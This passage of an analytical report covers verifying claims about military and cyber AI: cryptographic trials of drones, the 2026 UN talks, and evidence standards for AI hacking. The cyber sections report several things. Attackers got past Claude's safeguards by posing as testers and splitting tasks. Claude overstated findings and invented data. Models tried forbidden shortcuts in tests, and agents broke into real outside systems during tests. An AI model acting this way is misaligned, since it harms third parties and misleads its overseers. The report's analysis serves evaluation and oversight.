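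2. The company registers one commitment covering the model, the maps, the scoring weights and every other file on the drone.
3. The evaluator then draws the scenarios by lot and gives the company a commitment to them, so that the company can check later that nobody swapped an easy scenario for a hard one.
4. Before each flight, the evaluator sends the drone's secure chip a new random number, and the chip signs the hash of the loaded software. The drone flies only if this hash matches the registered one.
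5. In flight, the chip signs a running record of the camera frames, the mission settings, the model's outputs and the steering commands. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain.
6. The drone carries chalk and survives. The evaluator copies the footage and the signed record, reveals the scenarios and counts the hits.
7. The company supplies zero-knowledge proofs for the frames that the evaluator selects.

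The evaluator gets a success rate for a model it has never seen, and good evidence that the same model was used on every flight. The weights stay secret, but the company still reveals valuable information, because the footage and outputs show which vehicles the drone missed. This is the transparency dilemma again, and cryptography cannot remove it if the evaluator must see individual results. If both sides could accept a score without those results, a computer they both trusted could calculate it and release only the number of hits.

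### Ways to cheat in the trial

The mathematics covers the calculation between the camera and the output. A cheat would work at either end.

The chip signs whatever pictures reach it, so an accomplice could splice a transmitter into the camera cable and draw a bright square around the right vehicle. A simple program could then follow the square, and every signature and proof would still be valid. Moving the signing chip into the camera prevents this, but somebody on the range could still mark the vehicle with paint or an infrared lamp. Because of these risks, the evaluator still needs to control the range and run link-cut tests, and can also film the same scene with separate cameras and compare the pictures.

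The drone may also fly without using the model's output. A second computer or a person could steer it while the registered model runs with no effect on the flight. The record of steering commands helps only if the evaluator also compares it with the drone's actual flight path.

A compromised chip is worse, because a company with the chip's private key can sign any record it likes. Zero-knowledge proofs would still expose a false calculation, but they wouldn't expose invented footage. Rivals would also have to agree on whose chip to use, and few Chinese generals would trust an American chip, or American generals a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest that rivals could jointly make simpler verification chips in older factories, which should be possible because signing records takes much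 less computing power than running AI.

Finally, the drones in the army's depots may not run the tested model. The evaluator can draw drones from the stock at random and check a signed hash from each one's chip. If 100 of the 2,000 drones carried a different program, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only one drone did, the chance of sampling it would be about 3 percent. The owner could also change the software the day after the visit, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Their least speculative answer is a device that uses its own key to encrypt the model as it loads and can later show the model's hash, perhaps even from wreckage, so that a rival that shot the drone down could check what it had been running.

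Even an honest army will change its software often, because the enemy changes its camouflage. Each update breaks the match with the registered hash, so the owner has to register the new version and repeat at least part of the trial. A buyer can require this in a contract, but between hostile states, an update every two weeks would probably overwhelm any inspectorate.

None of these methods covers undeclared drones, because a valid signature shows only which program a particular chip ran at a particular time.

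### Cost and readiness

In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues rate rules for data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of effort, while rules for AI weapons would still be hard to verify by then. A data centre is vastly more complicated than a drone, but it stays in one place, draws a great deal of power and can hold monitoring equipment far too heavy for a drone. A weapon moves and may be destroyed in use, and almost any detail of its design could help an enemy defeat it.

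Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Their plan includes a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. One state would supply an encrypted model, the other would supply secret tests, and only the result would leave the centre. This would suit large planning models. It could also test how well a model recognises tanks in stored footage, but not how the drone carrying that model performs. Harack and colleagues are not certain that anyone can build such a centre securely.

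| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to a file | In everyday use | Shows only that the file is unchanged |
| Sealed engagement records | Small changes to how armies handle data | Somebody must eventually read the secret files |
| Inspection of the trigger | Needs weapons designed for it | Owners must open part of the weapon |
| Attestation in data centres | On some leading chips now | Attacks by whoever holds the chip |
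| Attestation on small weapons | Several years of work, as a rough estimate | The hardware is not known to exist |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work, but slowly | Computing time |

These estimates are in years of work, and reliable prices are scarce. The hardware need not be expensive. If a signing chip and its installation added $500 to a $30,000 drone, equipping 2,000 drones would cost $1 million, less than 2 percent of the order. Designing a chip that a hostile government could not break would cost far more, and so would staffing an inspectorate.

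### The UN talks of 2026

States have not agreed to use any of these methods on autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), each state should carry out its own legal reviews, test its weapons in realistic simulations and investigate incidents through its own internal mechanisms. States would be encouraged to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft had no provision for outsiders to check any of this work.

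The text became weaker before states adopted it in September. A transcript of the talks shows that the chair removed a paragraph about manufacturing and other matters (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). On 3 September Armenia's delegate still welcomed safeguards on reliability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the version that states adopted a day or two later no longer referred to reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability matters most here because a sealed engagement record is a way to trace how an attack came about.

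The chair presented the result the following week. The agreed elements covered the characterization of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. The chair's speech, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention inspections or any other international verification. Russia's delegate said at the same meeting that each state should decide how to exercise human control over such weapons. Under that approach, inspectors would have no common standard to apply.

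The November conference set its two-year timetable but, as far as public accounts show, reached no agreement on verification. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could also block inspections. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention, according to Anews.

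Governments can still take smaller steps, such as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what states may own. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI and see these measures as a more realistic start. Two rivals might describe their test procedures to each other or invite observers to an exercise. Such a description is easy to provide but proves little, though a state that had published its procedures would find it harder to explain why it hadn't applied them to a particular weapon.

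### Whether rivals would cheat

Sceptics often dismiss inspections of military software as too difficult to be worthwhile and expect rivals to cheat. Mittelsteadt concedes that a state with enough will and money could deceive every method in the CSET report, but defends the methods using a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Mittelsteadt adds that even a weaker method may discourage a state from cheating if it is unsure whether it would be caught.

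Software makes Nitze's standard very hard to meet, because a state with a tested attack mode in reserve can switch it on in an afternoon. Repeated inspections help less than independent ones would, because a mode hidden well enough to escape one inspection will probably escape later ones too. Five independent inspections, each with a 20 percent chance of finding the mode, would together find it 67 percent of the time.

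The sceptics' case also rests on the military value of the weapons. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have restrained many states without formal inspections. Drones that can attack through jamming are extremely valuable to an army under fire, so states might not give them up even with excellent verification.

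Fear of retaliation may restrain armies more than inspectors would. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Such restraint depends on each side knowing what the other has done. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the limits that both sides had kept on bombing cities collapsed. Autonomous weapons could cause more confusion. In Libya, for example, nobody could establish afterwards which mode the Kargu-2 had used. An army that had sealed its records on the day of an attack could later open them to show that an operator had chosen the target, or that a strike on civilians was an accident. Its enemy might not believe the explanation, but could check that nobody had written the records after the event.

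## Checking claims about cyber capability

Investigators who open an army's sealed strike records can compare them with craters and wreckage, but a break-in to a computer network may leave nothing an outsider can see, and the victim may not notice for months. The Lieber Institute article *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two Dutch military academics, describes activity in cyberspace as generally anonymous and very fast, which makes attribution slow and uncertain.

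Cyber tools also lose much of their value once shown, because an army that breaks into a real ministry to prove its capability reveals which flaw the ministry needs to repair. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary argues that the first to use AI to attack or defend software gains a "significant but perishable" advantage.

A cyber tool's effect depends on the flaws in its target. Suppose a tool can enter a network through any one of five flaws, and each is present in 30 percent of networks, independently of the others. The tool can enter 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, of networks. If software makers fix four of the flaws, that share falls to 30 percent, even though the tool hasn't changed. A claim about cyber capability should therefore give a date and describe the target's defences.

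### Finding flaws, breaking in and working alone

An announcement of an "AI hacker" can contain three separate claims: that the tool finds flaws in software, that it carries out a whole intrusion from first access to final goal, and that it does so without people. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. For example, a tool that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot retry would complete a 32-step intrusion only 19 percent of the time.

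Claims about how little human involvement a system needs are the easiest to inflate. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) applies a distinction from robotics between automated systems, which carry out predefined tasks, and autonomous ones, which adapt to situations their designers did not program. It sets out six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, an AI model suggests a plan and a person executes it. At level 3, the system completes attack sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs people for unusual cases. At level 4, it covers the whole job with minimal supervision. Level 5, with no human intervention under any conditions, was only an aspiration in June 2025. A system that needs a person to click before it proceeds reaches level 3 at most, and if a person can veto the result at any point, the system is not at level 5.

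The paper's main example is XBOW, a company whose AI tester topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where organisations reward people for reporting flaws. XBOW advertised a tester that "requires no human input", but XBOW's security team had reviewed the findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Mayoral-Vilches helps develop a competing tool, though the facts about the review come from XBOW itself.

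This standard seems too strict for an evaluator, because it treats a person who was allowed to intervene like one who had to. XBOW's search for flaws could be autonomous even if its submissions were not. Knowing how often the reviewers changed the outcome would be more useful. If they threw out one finding in a hundred, the tool would have done nearly as well without them, but if they threw out sixty, they did a large part of the work.

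### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the choice of which data to take.

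| Claim | What Anthropic reported | Evidence it published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds flaws | Claude found and exploited flaws in real systems | An outline of one example |
| Whole intrusion | A handful of successes among roughly 30 targets | No logs, technical traces or names of victims |
| Without people | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | A description of the request rate and the approval points |

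By the June paper's standard, the attack was level 3 at most, because it stopped at each approval point until a person responded. The percentage also depends on what Anthropic counted. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was between 1 and 14 percent. The operator's share of the decisions that could have stopped the attack would be far larger.

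Anthropic could see only what passed through its own model. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check every result carefully. They may have done much of that checking outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Suppose Claude did 90 hours of work and people spent 10 hours instructing it. The AI's share of the work would be 90 percent, but it would fall to 69 percent if people spent another 30 hours checking passwords and reading stolen files on their own computers.

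Claude received thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several a second, which is too fast for a person to type. (Anthropic's public summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later.) Anthropic treats this pace as proof that the model was working autonomously and not just assisting someone. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast too, so the pace doesn't show how much of the plan people had scripted in advance.

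Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published nothing they could use to check the account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security researcher, who doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else did. According to Anthropic's report, the attackers posed as security testers and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, which partly answers his objection. The company also said it had shared information with the authorities and affected organisations. They may be able to confirm parts of the account but have not done so in public.

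Anthropic benefits if people believe that its model is powerful and its security team alert. But it also admitted that its product had helped spies and had made things up, which a company is unlikely to invent, so the broad account is probably true. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, which nobody else can reproduce, and the report gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

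### Flaws that others can confirm

Claims about finding software flaws are the easiest of the three to check, because a program's maintainers can reproduce a flaw once somebody describes it. According to a column from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, central bankers worried in spring 2026 about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of unknown flaws. Publishing them all at once would prove the number but also help criminals. A developer can avoid that risk with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a file's content without revealing it.

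Suppose a company says its model has found 40 unknown flaws in widely used software. It writes a report on each flaw, publishes cryptographic commitments to all 40 reports on the same day, and sends the reports privately to the maintainers. As each repair reaches users, the company publishes the report on that flaw. Anyone can then check the report against its commitment to confirm that the company knew of the flaw when it published the commitments, and the maintainer can confirm that the flaw was real and new. The evaluator should count reports that the company never publishes as failures.

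An evaluator who cannot wait for the repairs can ask the maintainers about ten of the 40 reports, chosen at random. If ten of the 40 were worthless, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that the sample included none of them.

This procedure would suit China's 360 Digital Security Group, which RUSI notes has reported significant progress with its own system for finding software flaws. But the commitments would not show that AI found the flaws, because the company could have used human researchers or bought them. To test the system itself, an evaluator has to choose the software and make sure no one helps the system search it.

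### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held a public contest, which ended in August 2025, to test systems that search software for flaws and write repairs. Seven finalist teams entered systems they had built. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and team members could not help their systems once scoring began. Working repairs earned more points than discoveries, and inaccurate submissions lowered the score. Team Atlanta won with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.

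According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The 77 percent would be misleading as a success rate for any one system.

Planted flaws let the organisers measure what the systems missed, which is impossible for real flaws because nobody knows how many there are. But a flaw inserted for a contest may be easier to find than one that has survived years of review. The 18 real flaws the systems found partly offset this weakness. The results are good evidence that machines could find and repair flaws without help in 2025. They provide little evidence about intrusions, since the systems had the programs' source code and did not have to break into anything.

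### Machine-checked proofs

Some cyber claims are mathematical, and a computer can check them completely. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

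A reader can accept a theorem that Lean has checked without trusting Anthropic or understanding how Claude reached the result. But someone has to read the theorem's statement, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a weaker one. The new attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, growing more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, when n = 1,024, a running time of n raised to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of the exponential 2ⁿ but still far too many to carry out. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the American standards based on lattices.

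The Lean check would give the same answer if a mathematician had written every line, so it can't show that Claude did the work. Who did the work makes no difference to a government worried about its encryption, but a government trying to predict how many more attacks Claude might find would need to see the model's working records or, better, watch the model solve a new problem.

Code-breaking is one of the few cyber capabilities a state could prove without revealing its method. The evaluator encrypts twenty random numbers with new keys and hands over only the encrypted versions. If the state returns all twenty numbers, it can break that encryption, and the evaluator learns nothing about how. But rivals who hear of the result will change their encryption, so a state would probably do this only for a close ally.

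### Cyber ranges

To check whether a tool can carry out a whole intrusion, testers use a cyber range, a closed practice network where an attack harms nobody. The newest results come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The range imitates a well-protected company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers gave the models nothing but the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The testers had not planted a route to it.

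The table gives Mathur's run counts for Zero Energy, from *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the counts AISI published earlier in 2026 for two easier ranges. The last column gives the 95 percent lower bound.

| Range | Model | Successes | Success rate the runs support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | At least 78% |
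| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | At least 76% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | At least 30% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | At least 9% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | At least 9% |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure gives a lower bound of 66 percent on the model's success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed Zero Energy every time.

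Models have improved very quickly on these ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. No model had completed it before April 2026. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Evaluators who start from a low probability because last year's models failed are likely to make the same mistake.

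The test is also good evidence that the models worked alone. AISI ran it with the internet switched off, so no outsider could have reached the practice network. If the model runs on the developer's computers, someone at the developer could still secretly help it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, and in that time the model got through 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. That is about 1,300 a second, far faster than any person could work, although someone could still slip in an occasional hint. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to run the model on its own machines.

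The median run cost $168, so the 59 straight successes that support a 95 percent success rate would cost about $10,000, compared with millions of dollars for drone flights. But all those runs would take place on the same network. Twelve successes show that the model is reliable on that network, but they amount to only one observation about company networks in general. Getting more observations would require building more networks, which is the expensive part.

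Zero Energy also differed from a real network in ways that helped the models. The models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. A configuration error gave them more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Automated protection was running, but no security team was there to detect and respond to intruders during those 15 hours. Help Net Security also reports that one important Windows protection was off and that the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

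Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the network's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. His assessment seems fair. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve them.

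Testers also need to check the logs of successful runs for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes separate AISI tests in which all five models tried shortcuts, some explicitly forbidden. A score from such a test may overstate the skill it was supposed to measure. But if the claim is that a model can break into systems, a shortcut the testers didn't plan for may count as a success, since a real attacker would use it too.

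### Intrusions that nobody intended

During 2026 several AI models attacked real systems while their developers or evaluators were testing them. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

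These incidents are unusually credible evidence of capability because nobody had prepared the targets and the developers had good reason not to want the intrusions. They are also relevant to autonomy, since no operator approved the unwanted steps. A person secretly controlling the system is a much less plausible explanation here than in a sales demonstration.

The incidents do not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the systems that models tried and failed to enter. Agents acted outside the test in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, about 8 percent, but an agent can act against a target without getting in. The systems that models did enter may have been poorly protected. The incidents show that some models can break into some real systems without direction. This claim is narrower than any result from Zero Energy, but it does not depend on a simulation.

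### Watching attacks in use

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to its account, as described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software that security testers originally built for defensive work, which lets AI agents probe a network. They run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents search thoroughly, learn quickly from failure and cost little to run. However, the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and it considered nearly all the attacks preventable with good security practice.

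This supports a claim that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It is weak evidence about the most capable tools, because the NCSC also describes the current activity as noisy and easy to detect, and a state tool that moved quietly would be missing from the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security company, found the software on 8,105 machines, but such counts don't separate attackers from legitimate testers, who use it too.

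Defenders often recognise AI agents by sudden bursts of activity, as PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes. Bursts suggest automation, but automation is decades older than AI agents. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 of 1,000 attacks on a ministry and ordinary scripts carry out the other 900. If 95 percent of the agents' attacks and 60 percent of the scripts' attacks come in bursts, then agents carry out only 95 of the 635 attacks that come in bursts. Seeing a burst therefore raises the probability that an AI agent carried out the attack from 10 percent to about 15 percent.

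An intruder's ability to adapt is a better sign of AI use. The NCSC advises organisations to place decoys where no legitimate user would go, and a defender could use these to test the intruder. For example, a decoy page might ask a simple, newly written question. A script would fail, a person might need twenty seconds, and an AI agent could answer in two. If the intruder answered fifty different questions at that speed overnight, a model was almost certainly writing the replies. The defender still would not know who chose the ministry as a target or whether a person approved the next step.

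### From company models to secret state tools

States are unlikely to submit their best cyber tools to AISI. The public results still set a minimum for what states can do, because anyone can download a model with published weights (an open-weight model) and remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that such models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The NCSC cites an AISI estimate of four to six months, and expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. The two estimates are based on different tests, and AISI cautioned earlier in the year that a narrowing gap could not be used to predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability.

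An evaluator can judge a rival state's claim by comparing it with what open models can already do. If open models have achieved the claimed result on a cyber range, the claim is credible with almost no further evidence, since the state would need only to download a model and have some competent engineers. A claim well beyond that level needs separate evidence. The evaluator can test whether the claimed result is within reach of open models by running the best one against a copy of the network in question.

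A state may be capable of more than company results show, because it may have a secret store of software flaws, stolen passwords or an employee inside the target. Any of these could let a mediocre model succeed where a better one without them would fail. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has said that China is the best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this intelligence agency judgement rests on observed AI tools and how much on China's long record of conventional hacking.

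An ally could ask the claimant to run its tool on a cyber range that the ally has built. This would test whether the tool can carry out a whole intrusion and, with outside connections cut, whether it can do so without human help. But a range records everything, so the ally would also learn any secret software flaws the tool exploited. The claimant could withhold those flaws and show only what the tool finds during the test. The result would understate the tool's power but fairly measure the AI's part in it.

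A state could also claim credit for damage that everyone can see, such as a day-long failure of a rival's port computers. If it had beforehand published a commitment naming the port and the date, opening it would show that the state had expected the failure, but not whether an AI model, a team of hackers or a bribed technician had caused it.

Claims of restraint are the hardest to check, such as a state's claim that people approve every step of its cyber operations. Anthropic could describe where people had approved steps in the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using a model on Anthropic's computers. If a state runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no one else has such a record.
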